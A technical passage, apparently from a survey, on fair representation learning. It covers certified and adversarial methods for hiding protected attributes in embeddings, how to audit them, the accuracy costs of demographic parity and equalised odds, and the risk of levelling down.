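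FARE, another method with certificates, restricts the embedding to a finite set of values. Even the strongest attacker can then make only one guess for each value, so counting how many people from each group have each value is enough to bound its success. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that FARE kept unfairness low on new data, but that its certified limits on unfairness were often several times higher than the target.

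Their own method, FRG, lets the user choose the limit, $\varepsilon$. It is designed to ensure that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no yes-or-no classifier using the embedding has a gap in positive rates above $\varepsilon$. FRG sets aside some training data and uses the rest to train an encoder and then an adversary. It calculates a confidence interval for the adversary's gap on the data it set aside, and releases the encoder only if the whole interval is within $\varepsilon$. Otherwise it returns no solution.

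Suppose the reserved data contain 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the adversary labels 53% of the women and 50% of the men "woman". The measured gap is 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.0223. For $\delta = 0.1$, the upper end of the interval is about $0.03 + 1.645 \times 0.0223 = 0.067$. The encoder passes if $\varepsilon$ is 0.08 and fails if it is 0.04. With 20,000 people of each gender and the same measured gap, the upper end would be 0.038, and the encoder would pass at either value of $\varepsilon$.

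Luo and colleagues tested FRG on three datasets with $\delta = 0.1$. It kept the gap within $\varepsilon$ in at least 90% of runs and nearly always returned a solution. Several rival methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, stayed within the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data.

FRG's confidence level accounts for sampling error, but not for a weak adversary. The proof assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice FRG uses an ordinary trained network. If that network achieves a gap of 0.03 and a stronger attacker could achieve 0.20, the stated limit would be wrong at any confidence level. The guarantee also assumes that future data come from the same distribution and that the reserved sample is large.

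### Noise injection

In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) add noise to hide the attribute. They attach two small trainable modules to a frozen image network, one producing a task vector and the other an attribute vector. They shorten the attribute vector if its length exceeds $C$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to each of its entries, and join the result to the task vector. The task classifier uses the joined vector.

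They tested this on celebrity photographs, with smiling as the task and gender as the attribute. An attacker predicted gender with 99.0% accuracy from the attribute vector before noise, and with 52.1% from the joined vector. But the joined vector contains the task vector unchanged, and an attacker given only the task vector scored 68.3%. An attacker with the joined vector could match that by ignoring the noisy half, so the one that scored 52.1% had failed to learn. Always guessing the more common gender would have scored higher, at 57%. Increasing the attacker to ten hidden layers raised its accuracy only to 52.4%, so a larger network alone did not expose the problem.

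Repeated measurements are another weakness, because averaging $k$ independently noised copies divides the noise variance by $k$. When Tang and colleagues averaged 50 copies of the attribute vector, accuracy on the joined vector rose from 52.1% to 92.5%.

The noise does give a limited guarantee for the attribute vector by itself. Two vectors of length at most $C$ are at most $2C$ apart, so with $k$ noisy copies no attacker's balanced accuracy can exceed

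$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma = 5$, for example, the limit is 58% for one copy and 92% for 50. This protects a single stored copy much better than a service that returns a fresh one on every request. It does not cover the task vector, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee complete separation.

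### How to check an embedding

These failures suggest a checking procedure for anyone who wants to claim that an embedding hides an attribute:

1. Freeze the exact version of the encoder that will go into use, then train new attackers from scratch. Liu and colleagues' results changed within 800 training steps, so a test of an earlier version is not enough. Use separate validation data to choose between versions.

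2. Try several kinds of attacker, such as logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks of different sizes, each from several random starts. Run them on the original embedding too. An attacker that cannot find the attribute there is too weak to test the debiased version.

3. Divide the people into three sets, one for training the encoder, one for training the attackers and one for testing them. No person should appear in more than one set, because an attacker might recognise individuals instead of predicting the attribute.

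4. Compare accuracy with the majority rate, or use balanced accuracy, and report the margin of error. For an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ test examples. That is one point for 10,000 people but ten points for 100.

5. Test everything that leaves the system, including intermediate layers, averaged vectors, scores and generated text. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' scrubber reduced an attacker's F1 score for race to 58.2, where guessing gives 50, but the BERT embedding just before it still gave 69.7. If a vector has several parts, attack each part separately as well as the whole, and if it contains fresh noise, average repeated copies.

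6. Test within each task class as well as across all of them. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, attackers on Adult had an AUC of only about 0.57 after removal, where 0.5 is chance. Among people with the same true outcome, it was as high as 0.85.

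## Can training remove the wrong features?

An adversary should predict the protected attribute from the features that encode it. When the attribute correlates with the task label, the adversary can also predict it from features that the task needs, and the encoder then learns to remove those features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that removal can therefore damage the task features and leave the attribute's own features in place.

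### Present or used

An attribute is present in an embedding if an attacker can predict the attribute from it. A network uses the attribute if changing it, with everything else about the input fixed, would change the output. Suppose a network predicts profession from biographies, and most of the doctors in the data are men. An embedding that records only profession still helps an attacker predict gender, but changing the pronouns in a biography would not change the predicted profession.

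Attackers cannot show whether a network uses an attribute. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that had no reason to use a certain attribute, then trained attackers to predict that attribute from the classifiers' embeddings. The attackers' accuracy was about 50% when the attribute and task label were uncorrelated, and it rose with the correlation. Similarly, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues that a medical imaging network that encodes only signs of disease still reveals a patient's group if those signs are more common in one group.

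Kumar and colleagues also object that Elazar and Goldberg were too quick to conclude that removal had failed whenever an attacker succeeded. The objection is reasonable when the goal is fairness or robustness, but not when it is privacy. Elazar and Goldberg also balanced their main datasets, so the task label alone could not have revealed a writer's race.

### Why a classifier borrows task features

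A classifier will use correlated features if they make it more accurate, but Kumar and colleagues prove that it can use them even when the attribute's own features already predict the attribute perfectly. Their lemma concerns maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy approach this solution if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

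Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first represents gender, positive for women and negative for men, and the second represents profession, positive for doctors and negative for teachers. The data contain a female doctor at $(1, 1)$, a male teacher at $(-1, -1)$, a female teacher at $(3, -1)$ and a male doctor at $(-3, 1)$.

The gender coordinate alone classifies everyone's gender correctly, with a margin of 1. A classifier that weights both coordinates equally computes $(\text{gender} + \text{profession})/\sqrt{2}$, which is 1.41 for both women and −1.41 for both men. This classifier is equally accurate but has a larger margin, so maximum-margin training produces it.

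This happens because profession agrees with gender for the two people nearest the original boundary, the woman doctor and the man teacher. Tilting the boundary moves it away from them and closer to the other two, who were farther from it to begin with. The lemma's proof uses the same small tilt in the general case. If the attribute has only one coordinate, this agreement at the nearest examples is also necessary, and without it the classifier ignores the task features.

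Iterative null-space projection (INLP) shows the consequences most clearly. It trains a linear classifier for the attribute, deletes the direction that classifier uses, and repeats. In the example, INLP would delete the tilted direction. The woman doctor and the man teacher would both move to $(0, 0)$, so their professions would be lost. Another woman doctor, at $(3, 1)$, would move to $(1, -1)$. Her large gender coordinate would make her profession coordinate negative, so a classifier that had relied only on the profession coordinate would now label her a teacher.

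### Two projections that leave the adversary at chance

Kumar and colleagues give a similar two-dimensional example for adversarial training. The encoder projects profession and gender onto a single number, which both the task classifier and the adversary receive. The table gives illustrative values for four people under two projections, one using only profession and the other using $(\text{profession} + \text{gender})/\sqrt{2}$.

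| Person | Profession | Gender | Profession only | Profession and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman doctor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Man doctor | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Man teacher | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| Woman teacher | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.41 |

Both projections separate doctors from teachers perfectly and leave a logistic-regression adversary with 50% accuracy at predicting gender. But the margin for profession is 1 with the first projection and 1.41 with the second, so the task loss is lower with the second, which uses gender.

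Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, for any encoder that ignores the attribute, there is an alternative like this with the same adversary accuracy and a larger task margin. Under two further conditions, the alternative is also better on gradient reversal's combined objective, so training would move away from the encoder that ignores the attribute. The first is that the attribute and task labels agree at the examples nearest the task boundary. The second is roughly that the attribute's features help the task at its hardest examples more than they help the adversary at the adversary's hardest examples.

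A more powerful adversary would not necessarily help. In the table, the size of the profession-only number reveals gender, because the doctor at 1 is a woman and the doctor at 3 is a man. The number that uses gender is independent of gender, because each of its values belongs to one woman and one man. An adversary that could detect all dependence would reject the projection that ignores gender and accept the one that uses it.

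This conflict extends beyond these four people. If gender has a single coordinate, using that coordinate increases the margin only when the doctors nearest the boundary are all one gender and the nearest teachers are all the other. The profession-only number then also reveals gender for those people. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* describes the same problem in medicine, where making an embedding independent of group membership can require a model to treat similar patients from different groups differently.

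### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem assumes that a frozen encoder has already put the task features and the attribute's features in separate coordinates, and that each set predicts its own label perfectly. Training changes only a linear layer on top of the encoder, which feeds a linear task classifier and a linear adversary. The proof also restricts the adversary's input to the single number that the task classifier uses.

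Some of these assumptions make removal easier, since an encoder with separate coordinates has already separated the features, which is the hardest part. Others narrow the result, because an adversary normally receives the whole embedding and can detect gender in directions that the task classifier ignores. PASS, with its single trainable layer, is close to the theorem's setting, while networks trained end to end are much further from it.

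A deep encoder can avoid the problem in the table by mapping every doctor to 1 and every teacher to −1, which a linear projection of the two coordinates cannot do without using gender. Gender would then no longer increase the margin, and the embedding would be independent of it. This requires recognising every profession correctly from features unrelated to gender. Real task features are imperfect, and where gender correlates with the label, using it can improve accuracy as well as the margin. Deep networks are therefore at risk of the failure the theorem describes, but the theorem does not prove that they will fail.

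The theorem's result on equal accuracy and a larger margin does not depend on the encoder's adversarial loss, so it also applies to a uniform target. Its result on the combined objective covers only gradient reversal, but in the table the uniform-confusion loss is also lower for the wrong projection. With the best logistic-regression adversary, the average loss is 0.81 for the profession-only number and 0.69, the minimum possible, for the number that uses gender.

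Correlation between the protected attribute and other features also causes a problem for the uniform target, as it probably did on CIFAR-10S. If profession alone helps to predict gender, the confusion loss trains the encoder to hide profession too.

### The spuriousness score

Kumar and colleagues tested whether real networks use an attribute by looking at examples that break its correlation with the label. They trained networks on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to detect whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The attribute to remove was the presence of a negation word such as "never" or "nobody", which is more common in contradictions. The examples that break this correlation, called the minority group, are contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. A network that relies on negation words does badly on this group.

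The spuriousness score compares the accuracy of a classifier $f$ on the minority group with that of a clean classifier, meaning one that does not use the attribute:

$$\psi(f) = \left| 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_f(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}(S_{\min})} \right| .$$

If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time and $f$ is right 60% of the time, the score is $1 - 0.60/0.80 = 0.25$. A score of 0 means the two classifiers are equally accurate.

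It makes sense to look at the minority group because using the attribute can improve a network's score on ordinary test data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove limits on removal when the training and test data have the same distribution. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes this limit as a choice between erasing sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded and leaving performance unharmed.

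The score is reliable only if its clean classifier is a good baseline. Kumar and colleagues train the clean classifier on examples with a single value of the attribute, such as tweets by women, so that the attribute cannot help with the task. But a classifier trained only on women's tweets may do worse on men's tweets because it has never seen any, which would distort the baseline. Because the score uses an absolute value, it is also positive for a classifier that beats the baseline.

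For artificial text, the researchers could check the score by changing the attribute directly and measuring how much the prediction changed. The correlation between the score and this change was 0.83 when they flipped 10% of the labels at random and 0.95 when they flipped 30%. The reported p-values imply that each correlation was computed from only about six data points.

### What adversarial training did

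The main experiments used gradient reversal with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and trained the encoder along with both classifiers. Besides MultiNLI, the researchers used two Twitter tasks from Elazar and Goldberg. They tried to remove gender from the representation in the mention detection task, and race in the sentiment prediction task. They drew 10,000 examples for each task and varied $\kappa$, the share of examples whose attribute and task labels match. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the labels are uncorrelated, and at $\kappa = 1$ each determines the other. For each task, they chose the adversarial weight that removed the attribute best.

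On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score at every level of correlation but left it well above zero. The adversary's accuracy stopped near $\kappa$, the level the task features alone would allow, rather than falling to 50%. It was therefore impossible to tell from the adversary's accuracy whether the network still used negation words. On the two Twitter tasks, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the score compared with ordinary training.

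The artificial task was to detect whether a sentence contained number words, such as "fifteen". The attribute was sentence length, which the researchers varied by adding the word "pad" ten times. Without label noise, both ordinary and adversarial training scored zero. With 10% or 30% noise, ordinary training still scored zero, but adversarial training made the network use sentence length, and use it more at higher correlations. Stronger dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced this reliance.

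### Can removal make a clean classifier worse?

Kumar and colleagues propose checking that any removal method does not make a clean classifier start using the attribute. They trained clean classifiers on uncorrelated data from MultiNLI and the artificial task, then continued with adversarial training on correlated data. The spuriousness score rose in both cases.

The MultiNLI result does not show that the adversary caused the classifier to rely on negation words. The task classifier also trained on correlated data in the second stage, and ordinary training on such data produces the same reliance. In the researchers' comparison, ordinary training led to higher scores than adversarial training at every correlation. The experiment lacked a control in which a clean classifier continues with ordinary training on the same correlated data. The evidence against the adversary is stronger on the artificial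 task, because ordinary training left the score at zero there.

INLP also failed the check, and the cause is clearer because the researchers froze both the encoder and the task classifier. On MultiNLI, repeated projection reduced clean classifiers to random guessing at every correlation except $\kappa = 0.5$. Stopping early did not solve the problem on the artificial task. At $\kappa = 0.8$, changing the sentence length already moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points when accuracy first dropped.

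### Later tests and repairs

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) repeated the check on MultiNLI with a different attribute, two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. They trained a clean BERT model on pairs without the marks and applied several removal methods, including INLP, LEACE and a single linear adversary. All the methods reduced accuracy on uncorrelated test data, and the loss grew with the correlation.

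In a related test, they started from networks trained on correlated data. They think the projection methods failed because task features were lost, and the adversary failed because it left features of the protected attribute in place. Each of the two kinds of damage that Kumar and colleagues predict may therefore affect some methods more than others.

Their own method estimates the attribute and task directions together and requires them to be perpendicular. In the earlier INLP example, tilting the gender direction by 45 degrees would force the profession direction to tilt as well. The woman doctor and the man teacher would then both score 0 for profession, so the tilt would worsen profession prediction. The method also deletes a direction only if it predicts the attribute better than it predicts the task. It was the only method that left the clean BERT model's performance intact, although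 it merely matched LEACE on MultiNLI in the test that started from correlated training data.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents a more recent linear method that prevents linear classifiers from predicting the attribute while exactly preserving the embedding's covariance with the task label. This protects task information, but the preserved covariance includes any part that comes from the attribute.

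### Balancing the adversary's data

Balancing the data removes the most obvious way that task features can help an adversary. If half of the doctors and half of the teachers are women, profession does not help predict gender. Even the best adversary then gets 50% accuracy from an embedding that records only profession, so the confusion loss has nothing to remove. This fits the experience of Dinsdale and colleagues, who needed a balanced subset to remove sex from their age estimator.

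A classifier can still mix gender with profession when the data are balanced, because the lemma depends on the examples nearest the boundary. Both four-person examples above have one woman and one man in each profession, yet mixing the two still gives a larger margin. Ruling this out would require balancing the difficult cases too, and nobody knows in advance which those are. On the artificial task, INLP eventually destroyed the task features even at $\kappa = 0.5$.

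When the data can't be balanced, training can instead hide the attribute only among examples with the same task label. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) proves that, in its model of how bias arises, the optimal classifier is independent of the attribute within each label but not overall. In the tabular experiments of *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, which used normalizing flows instead of an adversary, removing the attribute within each label kept the task AUC within about 0.03 of that from ordinary training. But an adversary within each label can still use variation among examples with that label, such as the difference between the doctors at 1 and 3.

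If there is enough balanced data to train the whole network, an adversary may be unnecessary for fairness or robustness. Kumar and colleagues trained the clean classifiers for their adversarial tests on uncorrelated data, without an adversary. Using an adversary with a balanced subset is more useful when the subset is too small for the network to learn the task from, or when the embedding itself must hide the attribute.

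## What does removal cost when groups differ in the outcome?

If an embedding is independent of the protected attribute, every classifier that uses only the embedding satisfies demographic parity, even one that someone else trains later for another task. Madras and colleagues imagine a data owner who sells embeddings to companies that may not care about fairness, or may want to discriminate. With perfect removal, neither kind of company could use the embeddings to select one group more often than the other. But perfect removal reduces accuracy whenever the groups differ in the outcome. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a minimum for this loss in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

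### The lower bound

Suppose a firm's records mark 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants as suitable for a job. The base rates are $p_0 = 0.6$ and $p_1 = 0.3$. A classifier that selects only 45% of the men must misclassify at least 15% of them, judged by the records. In general, if a classifier selects a share $r_a$ of group $a$, its error rate $e_a$ in that group is at least $|p_a - r_a|$.

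The triangle inequality says that going from $p_0$ to $p_1$ directly is never longer than going through $r_0$ and $r_1$:

$$|p_0 - p_1| \;\le\; |p_0 - r_0| + |r_0 - r_1| + |r_1 - p_1| \;\le\; e_0 + |r_0 - r_1| + e_1 .$$

Demographic parity makes the middle term zero, so

$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1| .$$

In the example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.30 whatever encoder, adversary or loss is used, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more.

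The bound allows different splits of the errors between the groups. Selecting 45% of each group could give each an error rate of 15%. Selecting 60% of each could give an error rate of 0% for men and 30% for women. If 90% of applicants are men, selecting 60% of each group would then give an overall error rate of only 3%, compared with 27% for selecting 30% of each. Training for overall accuracy therefore favours putting all the errors on the smaller group.

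### Approximate removal

Real encoders achieve only approximate parity, and then the middle term stays in the inequality:

$$e_0 + e_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1| - |r_0 - r_1| .$$

If the firm accepts a gap of 10 percentage points between the shares of men and women it selects, the minimum for the summed errors falls from 0.30 to 0.20.

The gap in selection rates can't exceed the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings, which also limits an attacker's accuracy. If the best possible attacker has a balanced accuracy of 55%, that distance is 0.10, and no job classifier built on the embedding can have summed errors below 0.20. A perfect job classifier needs a distance of at least 0.30, which lets the best attacker predict gender with a balanced accuracy of at least 65%. The attacker could reach 65% from the suitability decision alone, by guessing "man" for everyone selected and "woman"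 for everyone else.

### The experiment on Adult

Zhao and Gordon trained networks to predict high income from the Adult census records, with gender as the protected attribute. The adversary took the last hidden layer as input and used the ordinary classification loss, with no uniform target. The paper reports the sum and difference of the two groups' error rates, and the separate rates below are calculated from these.

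| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.0% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and raised the overall error by less than one point. Increasing the weight to 50 added 3.5 points of error and barely changed the gap. At that weight, the network did worse on women than a rule that predicts a low income for every woman, which would be wrong 11.3% of the time.

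The results agree with the theorem but hardly test it. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under exact parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 19.7 points. The ordinary network's error rates already summed to 27.5 points, because income is hard to predict from these records. In principle, it could have reached parity without making more errors, so the bound doesn't explain the extra errors, which come from the training or the difficulty of the data.

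### When removal equalises error rates

Zhao and Gordon also prove a positive result. Let $n_a$ be the error rate of the best possible rule $h_a^*$ for group $a$. For any classifier that uses the embedding,

$$|e_0 - e_1| \;\le\; n_0 + n_1 + \mathrm{TV} + \min_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_a\bigl[\,|h_0^* - h_1^*|\,\bigr],$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the groups' embeddings and the last term measures how often the two groups' best rules disagree. If the outcome is predictable and the same rule suits both groups, removing the attribute makes the error rates similar.

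When base rates differ, two groups can't have the same distribution of embeddings and also share one error-free rule, because the rule would give both groups the same share of positive outcomes. The result is most useful where the lower bound requires no extra error. On Adult, the gap between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 points to 11.2 at the highest weight, and it never fell below 10.6.

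### Why the 2018 gains are possible

The bound depends on the base rates in the population where errors are measured, so it is consistent with Alvi and colleagues' finding that gender classifiers became more accurate when the encoder had to hide age. In the skewed training sets, every young face belonged to one gender and every older face to the other. The base rates for "woman" were therefore 0 and 1, and the error rates of a classifier satisfying parity between the age groups would sum to at least 1 on those images. The test set had equal numbers of men and women at every age, so the minimum was zero there.

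Removal can raise test accuracy in this situation because the correlation is specific to the training data. The training accuracy lost by removing age information would not have carried over to the test set.

The guarantee of parity can also fail when the population changes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports a test in which the encoder was trained on groups with equal base rates. As the researchers widened the difference in base rates in the evaluation data, the gap in positive predictions between groups grew from 0.02 to 0.19. An encoder trained to hide the group only among people with the same outcome kept a small equalised-odds gap, which was 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after it. This gap can stay small because a shift in base rates need not change the characteristics of people with a given outcome.

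### An adversary that sees the outcome

Training for equalised odds instead of demographic parity requires giving the adversary the true label as an extra input. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) gives it both the classifier's prediction and the label. The adversary can then use any correlation between gender and the true outcome from the label alone, so training penalises only the additional information about gender in the prediction.

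They tested the method on Adult with logistic regression. The accuracies in the table follow from the counts in the paper.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Share of high earners missed | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

The method achieved equalised odds, in that the remaining differences between men and women in the two error rates were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the method found only two more of the 590 high-earning women, while it missed 222 more high-earning men and wrongly labelled 193 more women as high earners. The miss rates became equal because the men's got worse, and women lost more accuracy than men did.

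Training was also delicate. Zhang and colleagues' first models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, and the team had to increase the adversarial weight gradually while lowering the learning rate.

### A bound for equalised odds

An adversary that receives only predictions doesn't protect a classifier trained later on the same embedding. Madras and colleagues instead give the adversary the embedding and the outcome label. Their demographic-parity score adds the shares of each group that the adversary identifies correctly, then subtracts 1. They calculate this score separately for each outcome and add the results.

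Unfairness, measured as the gap in false-positive rates plus the gap in false-negative rates, can't exceed the best adversary's total score across the two outcomes. The score for each outcome is the fraction of men identified correctly plus the fraction of women identified correctly, minus 1. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the men and 70% of the women who would repay, and 20% of the men and 25% of the women who would not. The gaps add up to $0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15$. An adversary could copy the lender's decisions and use them to predict who is a man and who is a woman. Among people who would repay, it predicts that those approved are men and those rejected are women, which scores $0.80 + 0.30 - 1 = 0.10$. Among the others, it predicts the opposite and scores $0.25 + 0.80 - 1 = 0.05$. Its total equals the lender's unfairness, and the best adversary scores at least as high. The adversary needs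 the repayment label because its rule reverses between the two outcomes.

Madras and colleagues tested whether this protection carries over to new tasks, using insurance claims and medical records from more than 60,000 patients. They trained an encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70, froze it, and then trained ordinary classifiers to predict ten medical conditions. Their embedding gave the fairest predictions for seven of the ten and reduced the equalised-odds gap by about 20% on average, with slightly less accuracy than the alternatives. Embeddings trained with an adversary that received only predictions and labels did not have this advantage. These results are encouraging but don't prove that the protection carries over, because the adversary was trained with a different outcome label and the formal guarantee therefore doesn't cover the new tasks.

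### The uniform target within each outcome

A uniform target also has to change. The adversary now outputs $q_a(z, y)$, the probability of group $a$ given the embedding and the outcome. If the embedding reveals nothing about the group beyond the outcome, the adversary's best output is

$$P(A=a \mid Z=z, Y=y) = P(A=a \mid Y=y),$$

which is uniform only if the groups are equally common among people with that outcome. With equal numbers of male and female applicants in the hiring example, men make up 67% of the suitable applicants and 36% of the rest. A uniform target would keep pushing on both sets of embeddings, although nothing remained to remove.

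Both corrections for unequal group sizes also work within each outcome. One is to use the group shares for that outcome as the target. The encoder then minimises

$$L_{\text{conf}\mid y} = -\sum_a P(A=a \mid Y=y)\, \log q_a(z,y),$$

whose gradient with respect to the adversary's score for group $a$ is $q_a - P(A=a \mid Y=y)$. This is zero at the ideal embedding.

The other keeps the uniform target and weights each person by $1/\bigl(D \cdot P(A=a \mid Y=y)\bigr)$, where $D$ is the number of groups. Suitable men then count 0.75 times and suitable women 1.5 times, while unsuitable men count 1.375 times and unsuitable women 0.79 times. The weights cancel the group shares, and the adversary's best output becomes

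$$q_a(z,y) = \frac{p(z \mid a, y)}{\sum_b p(z \mid b, y)} .$$

This equals $1/D$ for everyone exactly when people with the same outcome have the same distribution of embeddings in every group. Joint learning and unlearning can use a separate dataset that has only group labels. Both versions lose this practical advantage because their adversary and confusion loss also need the task label.

*Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) uses the group shares for each outcome as the target, but its adversary doesn't receive the label. On rotated digits whose class frequencies differed between rotations, this gave an average accuracy of 94.2% on unseen rotations, compared with 93.3% when the target was the overall shares and 92.6% with gradient reversal. Meeting this target doesn't guarantee equalised odds. The embedding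 in the earlier example, which is 1 for older men and younger women and 0 for everyone else, meets the target if the four groups are equally large, but an adversary that knew each person's age could infer everyone's gender from it.

### Comparing the two kinds of removal

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* provides the clearest comparison. The researchers widened the difference in base rates between groups by removing half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. For the two chest X-ray tasks, they removed half of the women with the disease. They then used normalizing flows to hide group membership either overall or within each outcome.

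| Dataset | Equalised-odds gap: ordinary | Overall removal | Removal within outcomes | AUC: ordinary | Overall removal | Removal within outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
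| COMPAS | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| X-ray, edema | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-ray, enlarged heart | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Removing the protected attribute overall widened the equalised-odds gap on four datasets and narrowed it on three, so it doesn't always make error rates less equal. Removing it within each outcome did better on six datasets and tied on Communities and Crime, where part of the comparison used fewer than 80 rows. The comparison uses an artificially large difference in base rates and no adversary, so these results may not carry over to adversarial training.

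The benefit looks smaller with an adversary. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, added a layer for each target class to the adversary, so that it could detect different traces of the group in each. They measured fairness as 100 minus the gap in true-positive rates, and chose the fairest model that lost at most 5% of accuracy on development data. On tweets, fairness rose from 92.9 with a standard adversary to 95.2, and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.3%. On biographies with 28 professions, fairness rose from 62.0 to 63.7, but this gain is smaller than the spread between runs.

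### Is demographic parity the right goal?

Demographic parity is usually not an appropriate goal in medical diagnosis. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women. A classifier that satisfied demographic parity would have to miss many women's cancers or raise many false alarms for men. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* likewise argues that differences are not unfair in themselves when they arise because a disease is more common in one group.

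Equalised odds avoids this problem but has its own drawbacks. One diagnosis can cover mild and severe disease. If the women who have it tend to be more severely ill than the men, removing sex from the embeddings of sick patients gives a severe case in a woman the same embedding as a milder case in a man. A predicted risk also stops meaning the same thing for both groups. On Adult, the error in the average prediction differed between groups by 0.02 after ordinary training, 0.15 after removal within outcomes and 0.23 after overall removal. A doctor or lender who reads the score as a probability would be misled more about one group than the other.

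The case for demographic parity is strongest when the labels are untrustworthy. Suppose that 60% of the female applicants were suitable, but prejudiced managers recorded only half of them as suitable. A classifier that selects the right 60% of both groups would make no real mistakes, yet its error rate for women, measured against the records, would be 30%. Zhao and Gordon's bound measures disagreement with the labels, so in this case it measures how much prejudice the classifier corrects. Equalised odds would treat the managers' decisions as the truth. Petersen and colleagues also accept that parity may be desirable for distributing scarce resources. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* concludes that there is no reason to prefer overall removal, which holds for diagnosis with reliable labels but is too strong for decisions like these.

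Neither criterion shows whether an embedding protects privacy. If the purpose is to stop a thief from learning anybody's gender, information about the outcome is also a leak, because the outcome correlates with gender. The owner then has to accept the loss of accuracy that comes from removing that information.

### Harm to the groups meant to benefit

A gap between groups can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. Researchers call a change "levelling down" when at least one group loses and none gains.

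Tan and colleagues looked for such harm in their 2026 benchmark. Compared with ordinary training, the adversarial method improved results for both groups on three of seven datasets. On three others, the stronger group gained and the weaker group lost 0.1 to 0.7 points. On the skin-lesion dataset HAM10000, both age groups did worse despite the selection rule meant to protect them. The weaker group lost more, with its AUC falling from 84.7 to 81.7.

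Aiming for equalised odds doesn't prevent levelling down. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that a method that adjusts decision thresholds met its target by making results worse for every group. The groups can only share a pair of error rates that is attainable for both, so the group that is harder to predict limits how good those rates can be. An audit that reported only the gap between groups would have recorded an improvement.

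Moving towards demographic parity can also take away positive predictions from people who need them. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studied a method that gives some training examples more weight. The method roughly halved the gap in positive predictions between groups, partly by lowering the rate for groups in which the predicted event was more common. That rate fell by 1.5 percentage points when such a group was a minority and by 0.4 when it was the majority. If the event is a disease that mostly affects a small group, the model would flag fewer of that group's patients.

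Other evidence is more favourable. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that bias mitigation substantially raised the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate in 22% to 88% of tasks, depending on the method, often with losses for the advantaged group. Results also depend on what the institution holds fixed. In simulations of an advertising platform, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that a fairness constraint could leave users worse off without helping any group. Requiring the platform to show as many high-stakes advertisements as before ensured that at least one group benefited.

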